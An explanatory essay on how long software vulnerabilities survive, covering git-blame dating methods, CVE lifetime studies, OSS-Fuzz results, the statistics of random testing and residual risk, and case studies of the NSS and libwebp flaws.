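Researchers use the change histories of open-source projects to study how long flaws survive, because experiments can measure how often reviewers miss a flaw but not how long it then stays in the program. These histories cover thousands of flaws that never became famous. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL for a little over two years, much less than the average of about seven years for known vulnerabilities in OpenSSL.

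### Tracing a repair back to the mistake

Most projects keep their code in a version control system such as Git, which records the date of every change, or commit. Git's `blame` command shows which commit last changed each line of a file. To estimate a flaw's lifetime, researchers start from the commit that repaired it, run `blame` on the lines the repair replaced, and assume the flaw began when those lines last changed.

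`git blame` often misdates a flaw because it shows the last change to a line, which may not be the change that introduced the flaw. If somebody renamed a variable in the faulty line last year, `blame` gives last year's date. Google's second repair of the `tx3g` flaw in Stagefright replaced the faulty check in Joshua Drake's patch, so `blame` would lead to that patch, although the overflow was older. The Linux kernel's Git history goes back only to 2005, so older flaws appear to date from then.

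Missing checks are particularly hard to date because the fix may only add lines, leaving no old line to trace. They are also common. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a study of 3,663 vulnerabilities, found that developers mostly removed them by adding input checks. On average, at least four commits contributed to each vulnerability, so even a correct starting date simplifies how the flaw arose.

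In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) dealt with added lines by running `blame` on neighbouring lines. They then averaged the dates of all the commits they found, weighting each by how often `blame` returned it. If three lines date from January 2010 and one from January 2014, the estimate is January 2011.

The researchers tested the estimation method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced by hand. It overestimated lifetimes by 117 days on average, and the true average was 1,248 days. The errors had a standard deviation of 933 days, so the estimate for any single flaw is unreliable. In a large group, overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out, and the margin of error for the average lifetime of 100 flaws is about 176 days either way.

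Identifying the exact commit that introduced a vulnerability is much harder. The developers of an earlier tool had checked a sample of its answers by hand and judged 96% correct. When Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the tool's rule with their hand-traced data, the rule was right only about 40% of the time. They think the developers were too optimistic because people also struggle to pinpoint where a vulnerability began.

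Even a perfectly measured lifetime may exceed the time during which a flaw was dangerous, as it did for the original Shellshock flaw.

### Old flaws in OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, traced each flaw by hand. They chose the operating system OpenBSD because its developers had long prioritized security. If even OpenBSD was not improving with age, less careful projects presumably weren't either. Their study covered seven and a half years, starting with version 2.3, released in May 1998.

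Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that period, 87 (62%) were already in version 2.3. At least 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since 2.3 either, so the 62% figure doesn't show that the old code was worse than the new. Half of the 87 were found within 2.6 years of version 2.3's release. The true median lifetime must be longer, because some flaws were older than version 2.3 and others were still undiscovered when the study ended.

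OpenBSD's developers did an extensive security audit before version 2.2, which came out about six months before 2.3. Many of the 87 flaws were therefore probably in the code during the audit, which suggests that experts looking for flaws missed them. But the study also counted flaws in outside software that came with OpenBSD, such as the Apache web server, and the audit may not have covered all of it. The developers also didn't publish the flaws they fixed, so nobody can calculate what share they caught.

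In Ozment and Schechter's study, reports of flaws dating from OpenBSD 2.3 fell from 58 in the first half of the study period to 28 in the second, too large a drop to attribute to chance. They fitted a statistical model to the gaps between reports and estimated that people had found 68% of these flaws, which would leave about 40. That estimate is uncertain because six of the seven models they tried failed tests of fit and prediction. Some flaws certainly remained in OpenBSD, including one that a language model found after 27 years.

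A fall in reports can mean that fewer flaws are left or that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter could not separate the two because vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or how skilfully. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had found no convincing decline in three of four other operating systems, and could not rule out that people would keep finding flaws at a constant rate for years. If so, finding and fixing flaws would do little to reduce the number left for attackers. Ozment and Schechter replied that the database he used did not reliably record which old versions a flaw affected, which could make flaws look newer than they were.

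In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both became less vulnerable over time, although today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code. The long record makes it more likely that repairs reduce the number of flaws in old code, but this takes years even in a project whose developers care about security.

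### Nearly 6,000 vulnerabilities in eleven projects

Alexopoulos and colleagues collected 5,914 CVEs from eleven large projects written mainly in C or C++. The flaws lasted about 4.1 years on average, with a median of just under 3. A tenth lasted more than nine and a half years. The table shows seven of the projects.

| Project | CVEs matched to a repair | Average lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
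|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 1,580 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg (video software) | 277 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | 1,498 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 1,473 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Apache web server | 132 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| OpenSSL | 144 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Tcpdump (network monitor) | 115 | 8.7 | 8.9 |

Lifetimes closely followed the average age of each project's code, so these differences don't rank the projects by security. A project that often rewrites its code has fewer places for an old flaw to survive. An intensive search, like the one in OpenSSL after Heartbleed, can also raise the average lifetime by finding old flaws.

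The lifetimes approximately follow an exponential distribution, as they would if every hidden flaw had the same chance of discovery each day, however long it had been there. With an average lifetime of 1,501 days, the chance of discovery is about 22% a year. On this model, a flaw unnoticed for ten years is no more likely to be found in the next year than one that is a month old. The long survival of a piece of code would then be weak evidence of whether it still contained a flaw.

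Within a single project, Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between memory errors, faulty input checks and other broad types of flaw. In an experiment by Braz and colleagues, however, reviewers found an SQL injection far more often than a missing check. The results may differ because flaws that reviewers catch before release don't get CVE numbers, so the lifetime data include only flaws that escaped any earlier review. Those flaws may vary less in how hard they are to find than the flaws programmers originally wrote.

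Across all the projects, the average lifetime of the flaws fixed each year also rose, by about 43 days a year. The increase was clear in Linux, Chromium and Apache, four other projects showed weaker signs of one, and the remaining four had no trend. Alexopoulos and colleagues favour the explanation that developers add flaws at least as fast as they remove them, while the code as a whole gets older. They think it less likely that developers now introduce fewer flaws and are working through the old ones, because the distribution of lifetimes would then have changed shape, whereas it stayed exponential and stretched.

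Part of the rise in the average may come simply from projects having longer histories, since a project with five years of history cannot have a ten-year-old flaw. Vulnerable code was also younger on average than code in general, and in Chromium the gap was growing, which could mean that its oldest parts have few vulnerabilities left.

### "Given enough eyeballs"

Lifetimes of several years count against a famous claim about open-source software. In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

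Raymond's argument was mainly about people who run the software, though the saying is often taken to mean that somebody will read public code and notice the mistakes. Each user puts a program to slightly different use, so a larger group runs into more of its bugs. Because users can also see the source code, they can report a problem precisely, and somebody in the group, not necessarily the one who reported it, will probably find the cause obvious. Raymond was trying to explain how thousands of part-time volunteers had produced a system as reliable as Linux, and his explanation is convincing for bugs that annoy users.

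Relying on many users to find flaws works much less well when the flaws have no symptoms. Millions of people used servers with Heartbleed, but ordinary use never exposed it. A fuzzer is more like Raymond's crowd of users than like a reader, because it tries the program in a huge number of ways. A sanitizer then makes the flaw produce a visible symptom.

In *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009), Meneely and Williams tested the saying on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They compared the number of developers who had changed each file with the file's known vulnerabilities. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Files worked on by otherwise separate groups of developers were also more likely to have one.

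This is strong evidence against using the number of contributors as a sign of safety, but only indirect evidence about the effect of having more readers. The study counted people who edited a file, and each of them could add a mistake as well as notice one. Files that many people edit also tend to be large and important, which makes flaws more likely and attracts people who search for them.

The lifetime figures don't show whether having more developers shortens the life of flaws either. Chromium has far more developers than OpenSSL had, and its flaws have shorter lives, as Raymond would predict. But Google also fuzzed Chromium heavily, and Chromium's code is younger. Linux has thousands of contributors, and its flaws still lasted nearly five years on average.

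Steve Marquess defended the saying by arguing that there have to be enough eyes. That makes it almost impossible to refute, because anyone can explain an old flaw by saying that too few people had looked. The number of people who could have examined the code is a poor guide to how many did. The bursts of discoveries in OpenSSL and Stagefright do support a narrower claim, that old flaws are found quickly once people search seriously.

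### Clearing the backlog

Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reports that its continuous fuzzing service found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects in its first five months, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. By May 2025, the service had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page on GitHub. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, announced that an AI agent would now also write patches for some of the memory errors that OSS-Fuzz finds, with Google engineers reviewing each patch for now.

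Those totals combine flaws that had existed for years with mistakes developers had recently made. To study the difference, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, numbered the fuzzing sessions of 878 projects, most of which ran one a day. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects, and the second found one in 20%. The figure fell below 5% by the 26th session and then stayed around 2%, even after thousands of sessions.

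A backlog of old bugs would produce a high rate of reports at the start. To test this explanation, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, traced 8,114 OSS-Fuzz bugs to the commits that had probably introduced them. Of these bugs, 47% predated the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. The number of new reports declined over time in 95% of projects, but in only 52% when the older bugs were excluded, which is about what chance would produce. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from clearing the backlog, rather than from developers making fewer mistakes. Since the projects were growing, however, a steady number of new bugs could still mean fewer per line of code.

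*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs from 316 projects and found that OSS-Fuzz detected them a median of five days after they appeared. The median was 32 days for bugs that made a program run too long, perhaps because fuzzers make little use of how many times a loop repeats. Among the bugs that developers fixed, the median time from report to fix was 5.3 days.

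Keller and colleagues report a median lifespan of 324 days, far longer than Ding and Le Goues's five, mainly because the two studies date the start of a bug differently. Ding and Le Goues used the date assigned by OSS-Fuzz, which checks at which commit the failure began. Keller and colleagues searched the project's whole history, including the years before OSS-Fuzz tested it. Five days is therefore the better guide to how soon fuzzing catches a new mistake in code it already tests, and 324 days to how long the bugs it finds have been there. Slow repairs don't explain the difference, since Keller and colleagues found that developers typically responded within two days.

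Neither figure includes new mistakes that the fuzzer hasn't found, and some new code never gets fuzzed. Shirai and colleagues found that the code of the encryption library Mbed TLS grew steadily while the number of lines the fuzzers ran stayed nearly constant. Across all projects, 52% of sessions that found a bug had run new lines, compared with 21% of sessions that found nothing.

### Flaws missing from the record

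Comparing fuzzing with other ways of finding flaws is difficult because the two main records leave out different things. CVE studies miss most of what fuzzers find. Ding and Le Goues could connect only 98 of the bugs they studied to a CVE, although thousands involved dangerous memory errors. A flaw that OSS-Fuzz catches after five days is usually fixed without getting a CVE number, while one that survives into several releases is more likely to get one. Average lifetimes based on CVEs are therefore longer than the average for all the vulnerabilities that developers find and fix.

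This may explain why, through 2020, Alexopoulos and colleagues saw neither of the changes they expected in the lifetimes of Linux memory flaws: a rise as modern fuzzing, which began around 2016, uncovered old flaws, and then a fall. Memory flaws followed the same trend as other kinds. Fuzzers had found more than 3,000 Linux bugs by then, but most had no CVE. Some of those with CVEs were very old flaws found years after fuzzing had started.

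Fuzzing records mainly contain flaws that crash a program, hang it or set off a sanitizer, so a missing password check would not normally appear in them. In Ding and Le Goues's sample, 52% of bugs belonged to types that mainly make a program stop or run out of resources. Another 14% were dangerous reads, the group that includes Heartbleed, and 2% were buffer overflow writes.

Keller and colleagues compared the bugs OSS-Fuzz found with the published vulnerabilities (CVEs) of the same projects. Only 9.2% of the bugs were of a type that also appeared among the project's CVEs. The true overlap is probably higher, because the researchers could match only 31 of OSS-Fuzz's 80 crash types to a standard category. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect fuzzing to replace other ways of finding flaws.

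Flaws that nobody has found are missing from both records, which makes recent code look better than it is. Suppose programmers introduce 100 flaws on the same day, and people find 50 of them after one year and the other 50 after twenty. Five years after that day, the record contains only the first 50, with an average lifetime of one year, while the true average for all 100 is ten and a half years.

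The venture firm Pebblebed published an analysis of Linux bugs of all kinds, and FAUN.dev reports from it that developers found 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year. The data end in January 2026, so the 69% is a share of the bugs known by then, a total that leaves out any bug from 2022 that takes ten years to find.

In the same analysis, bugs fixed in 2025 had an average lifetime of 2.8 years, compared with 2.1 years for bugs fixed over the full history. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* gives the 2.1-year figure. FAUN.dev attributes the higher average to survivorship bias. The lower average is also biased, because it includes fixes from the first years of the Git history, when no recorded bug could be more than a year or two old.

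The record of known flaws also changes when people search in a new way. In 2026 Google began using AI to look for vulnerabilities across Chrome, the browser it builds from Chromium. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* reports that two releases then fixed more security bugs than the previous 23 combined. One of the flaws had been in the code for more than 13 years, whereas the average known vulnerability in Chromium had lasted about two years.

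## What random search can reach and what a clean run shows

A flaw can survive for years because nobody tests the code that contains it, or because the tests have almost no chance of hitting it. Probability theory can quantify that chance. It also shows how far a program's owner should trust a fuzzer that has found nothing.

### Four bytes at once or one at a time

Suppose a flaw is in code that runs only if four particular bytes of the input have the right values. They have 256⁴ possible combinations, or about 4.3 billion, so a blind fuzzer that fills them at random needs that many tries on average. At 3,200 tests a second, the speed Joshua Drake reached on Stagefright, this takes about 15 days.

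If the program checks the bytes one at a time, as djpeg did with the start of a JPEG, a coverage-guided fuzzer can get them right one by one. Each byte takes 256 tries on average, so all four take 4 × 256 = 1,024, or about a third of a second. The advantage over blind fuzzing grows quickly with length. Eight bytes would take 2,048 tries, or about two-thirds of a second, while a blind fuzzer would need over 180 million years.

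The figure of 1,024 tries assumes that the fuzzer changes the right byte at each step. If it instead changes one random byte at a time in a 25,000-byte file, each step takes 25,000 × 256 = 6.4 million tries on average, and the four steps together take a little over two hours. That is still far less than the blind fuzzer's 15 days, even though the 15-day figure assumes that the blind fuzzer changes only the right four bytes.

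Coverage feedback doesn't help if the program compares all four bytes of the value in a single step, because a partial match then produces no new coverage. Adding the value to the fuzzer's dictionary or having the compiler split the comparison into smaller ones often solves this.

A checksum is harder for a fuzzer to get past. It is a number calculated from the rest of the file, which the program recalculates to detect damage. Almost any mutation makes the stored checksum wrong, so the program rejects the file before reaching the code being tested. A 32-bit checksum matches by chance about once in 4.3 billion tries, and a dictionary doesn't help because the correct value changes with the file. Usually somebody has to turn off the check for testing or write a harness that fills in the correct value.

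The odds can be much worse. In January 2015 OpenSSL fixed an error in its routine for squaring large numbers, which gave a wrong answer for only one input in 2¹²⁸. Adding two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and Wheeler calculates that trying them all at 800 million a second would take 13.5 sextillion years. Hanno Böck concluded on his blog, The Fuzzing Project, that random testing would never find a bug like OpenSSL's.

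Yet he also reported that Ralph-Philipp Weinmann had found the squaring error again using AFL and a very simple test program. The odds of one in 2¹²⁸ apply when every input is equally likely, but AFL tries extreme values more often, and these are more likely than most to trigger carry errors. Branches in the code may also have helped guide its search. Weinmann already knew about the bug, so his result doesn't show that AFL would have found it without that knowledge. But Böck then used AFL to find a new error in OpenSSL's arithmetic, CVE-2015-3193, by comparing its results with those of another library.

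When OpenSSL's developers asked him to run the same kind of test on their code for authenticating messages, AFL reported only two paths, though it usually finds dozens within seconds. Programmers often write cryptographic code without branches, because if the path a program takes depends on a secret, its running time can reveal that secret. Code without branches gives AFL almost no feedback.

### A hundred times the machines

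Running fuzzers on more computers helps less than one might expect. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran AFL and libFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They fuzzed one set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, 20 times for six hours at a time.

The researchers simulated larger groups of machines by rescaling the times in their records, so that something found after an hour on one machine counted as found after 15 minutes on four. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead. In a small check with real parallel runs, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share their discoveries did little better than 32 blind ones.

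If search time falls in proportion to the number of machines, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find the flaws that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But in a fixed time, each doubling of the number of machines added only roughly the same number of new flaws. Using 32 machines instead of one for eight minutes added only about four across the 25 programs.

If each test has probability *p* of exposing a particular flaw, the chance of finding it within *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. While *np* is small, this is close to *np*, so doubling the number of tests roughly doubles the chance. The chance reaches about 63% at *n* = 1/*p*, and soon afterwards the flaw is almost certain to have been found.

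If ten flaws have probabilities of one in a thousand, one in ten thousand, and so on down to one in a trillion of being found by each test, a million tests find 3.7 of them on average, ten million find 4.7 and a hundred million find 5.7. Each additional flaw takes ten times as many tests as the last, whereas testing ten times as fast would find the same flaws again in a tenth of the time.

Böhme and Falk apply their law to a company that has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. It moves to 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker running the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines should then find at most about five more. They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines finds one at 15% or less, but they seem to have left out a factor of five. Doubling the number of machines is 15% of a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic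 scale, so the attacker should expect to find up to 15% of five bugs, or 0.75, which means roughly even odds of finding at least one.

The law depends on flaws differing enormously in how hard they are to hit. If they were all equally hard, a moderate increase in effort could find nearly all of them. Böhme and Falk infer this variation from the shape of their results. Older evidence appears in Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), which cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

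On libxml2, a library that reads XML files, AFL's coverage unexpectedly began to rise faster. Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months and found two phases, each of which fitted the law separately. AFL may have got past an obstacle and reached a new region of code.

A better harness or seed can have the same effect immediately. Böck rediscovered Heartbleed and Michal Zalewski found new Bash flaws, each within hours. In both cases a suitable setup had been missing, and running an unsuitable one on a million more machines would not have helped.

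### Three divided by the number of tests

If a fuzzer runs for a long time and all *n* tests pass, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" assumes that every test has the same chance *p* of exposing a failure, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* tests pass is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ for small *p*. This equals 5% when *np* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so if the failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty.

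In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can't rule out a true rate of 3%.

If all 5.8 billion tests in a three-week run like Drake's pass, the rule puts the failure rate below about one in 1.9 billion. The code could still contain a flaw that needs one exact four-byte value, because such a flaw has a rate of one in 4.3 billion and the run would miss it 26% of the time. The run would almost certainly miss a flaw that needed two such values at once.

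The count also has to restart after every repair, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Drake paused his three-week run to fix bugs, so only the tests after his last fix could count towards a clean run.

A more serious problem for security is that the bound describes only inputs chosen by the fuzzer. An attacker who has read the code and knows the four bytes will send them on the first attempt, however rarely a fuzzer would produce them. The failure rate is useful for predicting accidents if the tests resemble ordinary use. Security against an attacker depends on whether a harmful input exists and how hard it is to work out, and the rule of three measures neither. At most, it limits how many failures someone could expect from running the same fuzzer for a much shorter time.

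The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but in coverage-guided fuzzing they are not. AFL makes new inputs from those it has kept, so one lucky test changes the odds for every later one. If AFL can't get past a checksum, all 5.8 billion tests may exercise the same small part of the program. The clean run then gives almost no evidence about the code behind the checksum. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that there is no general way to decide whether a fuzzer could ever reach a given piece of code.

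### Estimating the risk that remains

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing failed. A fuzzer also records which paths its tests took, and Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) uses these records to estimate the residual risk, meaning the chance that the next input exposes a new vulnerability. The method comes from ecology, where researchers use the species they have already seen to estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species.

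Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the basic formula while breaking German naval codes. It divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of observations. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* demonstrates it by simulating 2,000 coded messages, each with a three-letter key. Of these keys, 802 appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would have a new key was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. In a further 1,000 messages, 41.2% had a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

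For a fuzzer, each path through the program counts as a species. A flaw can also lie on a path that earlier tests have taken, as Heartbleed did, so Böhme divides the inputs on each path into a harmless kind and a harmful kind. If no test has failed, every harmful kind is still undiscovered, so the chance of finding any new kind is at least as high as the chance of finding a harmful one. In one of Böhme's runs, the chance that a test would find a new path had fallen to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. At 3,200 tests a second, that would mean one new path about every four hours.

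Applying the formula to coverage-guided fuzzing makes the risk look too low, because the chance of hitting a particular error rises as the fuzzer collects better inputs, while the formula averages over the whole run. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias and propose two kinds of correction. One counts only the tests since the fuzzer last added inputs to its collection. The other makes a separate estimate for each input in the collection and combines the estimates according to how often the fuzzer chooses each input.

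For blind fuzzing, the usual estimate is instead too high when it counts pieces of code rather than whole paths. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test enters a long stretch of new code. About a thousand pieces of code have then run exactly once, and the estimated probability jumps from 0.04 to an impossible 10.21. Their method counts the tests that contain such pieces and gives 0.03. On eight real programs, its typical error was about a fifth of the old method's.

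They also tested four programs with bugs that blind fuzzing could find within a day. The new estimates were closer than the old ones but still too high by average factors of about 40 to 350. Upper limits this loose are safe to use but give little idea of the real risk.

These estimates are mainly useful for deciding when to stop fuzzing. A very low residual risk means that more of the same fuzzing will probably be a waste of time, but the program may still contain a flaw. The OpenSSL squaring error, for example, existed even though a random input had only a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of exposing it. The Fuzzing Book wrongly describes residual risk in its closing summary as the probability that an undiscovered bug exists.

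### A billion hours without a failure

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence testing could give in software that lives depend on. They calculated that if a program has run for a time *t₀* without failing, someone who knows nothing else about it should put its chance of surviving a further time *t* at *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). After three weeks without a failure, that person should expect a 50% chance of one in the next three weeks of similar use.

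Civil airliners had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. By this formula, testers would need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion without one. Fixing faults along the way doesn't avoid the problem, because the common faults show up first and the later ones take longer to find. In tests of one command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

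Testers usually know something about a program before they test it, and that knowledge can change what they conclude from a clean run. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including all available information in the calculation, partly because different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. Littlewood and Strigini agree in principle, but they found that nearly all the confidence would have to come from evidence other than the testing. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants a 50% chance of a million more failure-free hours must already believe the program is roughly that reliable before testing begins.

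Faster computers have since made very long tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic argument still held, because with so many tests the main doubt becomes whether the harness and the oracle are right.

The software may still be safe despite this argument, which is about what anyone could have known before the aircraft flew. Strigini (2025) notes that scheduled air transport has been remarkably safe. Böhme's attacker searches for the input that causes a disaster, but ordinary flying involves no such search.

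### Is there a comparable estimate for human review?

No established method estimates the risk that remains in code after people have reviewed it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a safety standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the defect detection rate, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

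Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance that a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n* will succeed again. For someone with no prior knowledge, that chance is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a review team had cleared ten programs, all of them truly free of serious flaws, the formula would give 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance of failure on the next. But the formula treats the programs as similar, independent cases, and it requires knowing that all ten reviews succeeded. Known vulnerabilities last about four years on average, so nobody could be sure of that soon after a review.

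The ecologists' approach works better if several people review the same code separately. The statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of unseen species by squaring the number seen exactly once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice, a method The Fuzzing Book also explains. In code review, the species are flaws, and the two counts are the number found by exactly one reviewer and the number found by exactly two.

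The detection rates from the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues allow a rough test of the estimator. Suppose a program has 100 SQL injections and 100 missing checks, and five people review it independently. On average they find 169 of the flaws, of which 46 have one finder and 40 have two. The estimator gives 46²/80, or about 26 missed flaws, which is fairly close to the true number of 31. But if the program also had 50 flaws that none of the five knew how to recognise, the estimate would still be 26. The estimator is also not useful when the reviewers find no flaws at all, because a review has nothing equivalent to the paths a fuzzer can count.

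How much a clean review shows depends on how often reviewers miss that kind of flaw. Suppose one change in ten contains a missing check like those in the experiment, where reviewers found 21% of them. After one reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there falls only from 10% to about 8%. Five independent clean reviews would lower it to 3%. For an SQL injection, which 65% of reviewers found, a single clean review would lower the chance from 10% to about 4%.

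These percentages, unlike a fuzzer's residual risk, concern whether a flaw exists, which is what matters against an attacker. But the one-in-ten figure used to calculate them is invented, and the detection rates come from volunteers reading 140 lines of Java. Nobody has measured those rates for specialists auditing a library like OpenSSL.

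## Flaws that years of fuzzing also missed

Fuzzers have also missed serious flaws for years, some of them in code that they ran constantly. The best-documented cases are in Mozilla's encryption library NSS, Google's image library libwebp, and OpenSSL. OSS-Fuzz had tested all three for years, and researchers have since worked out why it missed these flaws.

### A signature longer than its buffer

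Network Security Services (NSS) verifies digital signatures, among other things. To do this, it copied each signature into a buffer of 2,048 bytes, which is enough for absurdly large keys. It never checked that the signature fitted. Ormandy (2021), who found the flaw, could crash NSS with three commands that made an oversized certificate and asked the library to verify it. The code for one signature type did contain a length check:

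`if (sig->len != sigLen)`

Mozilla's cryptography library, NSS, compared a signature's length with the length implied by the key, but an attacker supplies both, so an oversized signature could overflow the buffer. The excess bytes could overwrite a pointer to functions that NSS was about to call, which might let the attacker take over the program. Mozilla (2021) rated the flaw, CVE-2021-43527, critical. It affected programs that used NSS to verify signatures, such as Thunderbird and LibreOffice, but not Firefox.

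The faulty code dated from October 2003 and became exploitable in June 2012, when developers reorganised it. In 2017 they added a new signature type and made the same mistake again. By 2021, fuzzing by Mozilla and OSS-Fuzz had missed the flaw, as had separate fuzzing by Google's Chrome team, which used NSS until 2015. Coverity's static analyser had been scanning the code since 2008. Mozilla also built NSS every night with AddressSanitizer, which easily detects this kind of overflow.

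The fuzzers missed the flaw mainly because Mozilla tested each part of NSS separately. One harness decoded random data into objects such as public keys and then discarded them. It could have produced an oversized key, but it never used a key to verify a signature. Other harnesses did run the verification code, but always with the same few built-in certificates. OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of all the harnesses, so decoding and verification both looked well tested, even though no harness passed a randomly generated certificate from one to the other.

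Ormandy also blames a 10,000-byte limit on the fuzzers' inputs. This probably mattered less, since he says a few kilobytes were enough to trigger the flaw. He recommended raising the limit to 16,777,215 bytes, the largest certificate a server can present in TLS.

He found the flaw while trying out a new measure of coverage. His fuzzer recorded the chain of function calls that led to each piece of code, so reaching the same code by a different route counted as new coverage. It also split certificates into parts and recombined them. But he saw no reason why even rudimentary fuzzing could not have found the flaw earlier.

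Ormandy's statement that Mozilla "did everything right" is fair in comparison with other projects, few of which did as much. But his recommendations all concern decisions that people had made about what the harnesses did with decoded objects, how large an input could be, and how OSS-Fuzz reported coverage.

### Four valid tables and one invalid one

The libwebp flaw, CVE-2023-4863, was much harder to trigger. WebP's lossless format uses Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. Each image file describes its own codes, and libwebp uses this description to build five lookup tables, one after another in a single block of memory.

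The developers had calculated the largest table that any valid set of codes could need. For the simplest kind of lossless image, the limits for the five tables were 654, 630, 630, 630 and 410 entries, so libwebp reserved room for 2,954 in total. These limits were correct for valid codes, but libwebp wrote each table before it had finished checking that the codes were valid.

An attacker's file therefore starts with four valid tables of the maximum size, which leave room for 410 entries. It then describes an invalid fifth table that needs more, 414 in one example. libwebp writes past the end of the block before it rejects this table. The security researcher msuiche points out in *Researching BLASTPASS* that the compression library Brotli has similar code but was safe because it checks the codes before building the table.

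Defenders learned of the flaw only after attackers had used it. Apple and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported it to Google on 6 September 2023. In Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, Ben Hawkes thought it likely that the same flaw was used in an attack Citizen Lab had just discovered on the iPhone of someone working for a civil society organisation in Washington. That attack installed Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, without the owner doing anything. Noxen's *CVE-2023-4863* lists the affected versions as 0.5.0 to 1.3.1. Version 0.5.0 came out in December 2015, so the flaw was in released code for nearly eight years.

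The existing harnesses could reach the flaw and the oracle could detect it, but the fuzzers had never produced a file that triggered it. The Firefox bug report, *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*, records that Mozilla's existing fuzzer detected the overflow when an engineer gave it the attack file. Two of libwebp's seven OSS-Fuzz harnesses also crashed on that file. Hawkes needed about three working days to make such a file, even though he could read Google's fix and had expert help.

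In SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, the lead developer of AFL++ tested whether a fuzzer could have found the flaw. He ran AFL++ in many different configurations for three days and found no crash. When he supplied a seed that already contained two-thirds of the necessary tables, AFL++ still took about 40 hours to find one. He estimated that without such help a fuzzer would need far longer than thousands of years, because it would have to guess about 20 exact bytes with no feedback when it got one right.

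An earlier version of his article said that AFL++ had found the flaw, but he later discovered a partly corrupted file among the seeds. Michal Zalewski had warned about this kind of unintended help when Hanno Böck rediscovered Heartbleed.

The corrected experiment may have erred in the other direction. To save time, the developer had AFL++ measure coverage only in functions on the path to the crash. But his published list of those functions omits `BuildHuffmanTable`, which contains the flaw, and the function that calls it. If he used that list, AFL++ had no feedback from the code it most needed to explore. The years of fuzzing on OSS-Fuzz are better evidence, because its harnesses covered WebP's lossless code extensively. After the fix, Google also released a fuzzer specifically for the Huffman code, and it did not find the flaw when Hawkes ran it briefly.

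Hawkes suspects that the attackers found the flaw by reading the code. A reader would see libwebp reserve the block, notice that nothing checked the later writes against its size, and have to work out whether that was safe. Most auditors would give up before finding that it wasn't, because the Huffman code is so difficult. This is only a guess, but if Hawkes is right, a persistent reader found a flaw that years of fuzzing had missed.

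He contrasts this case with an overflow in the font-drawing library FreeType that attackers had also exploited before defenders knew of it. FreeType had been heavily fuzzed too, but none of its harnesses used the library in the way needed to trigger the overflow. A better harness would have exposed it, whereas libwebp already had suitable harnesses.

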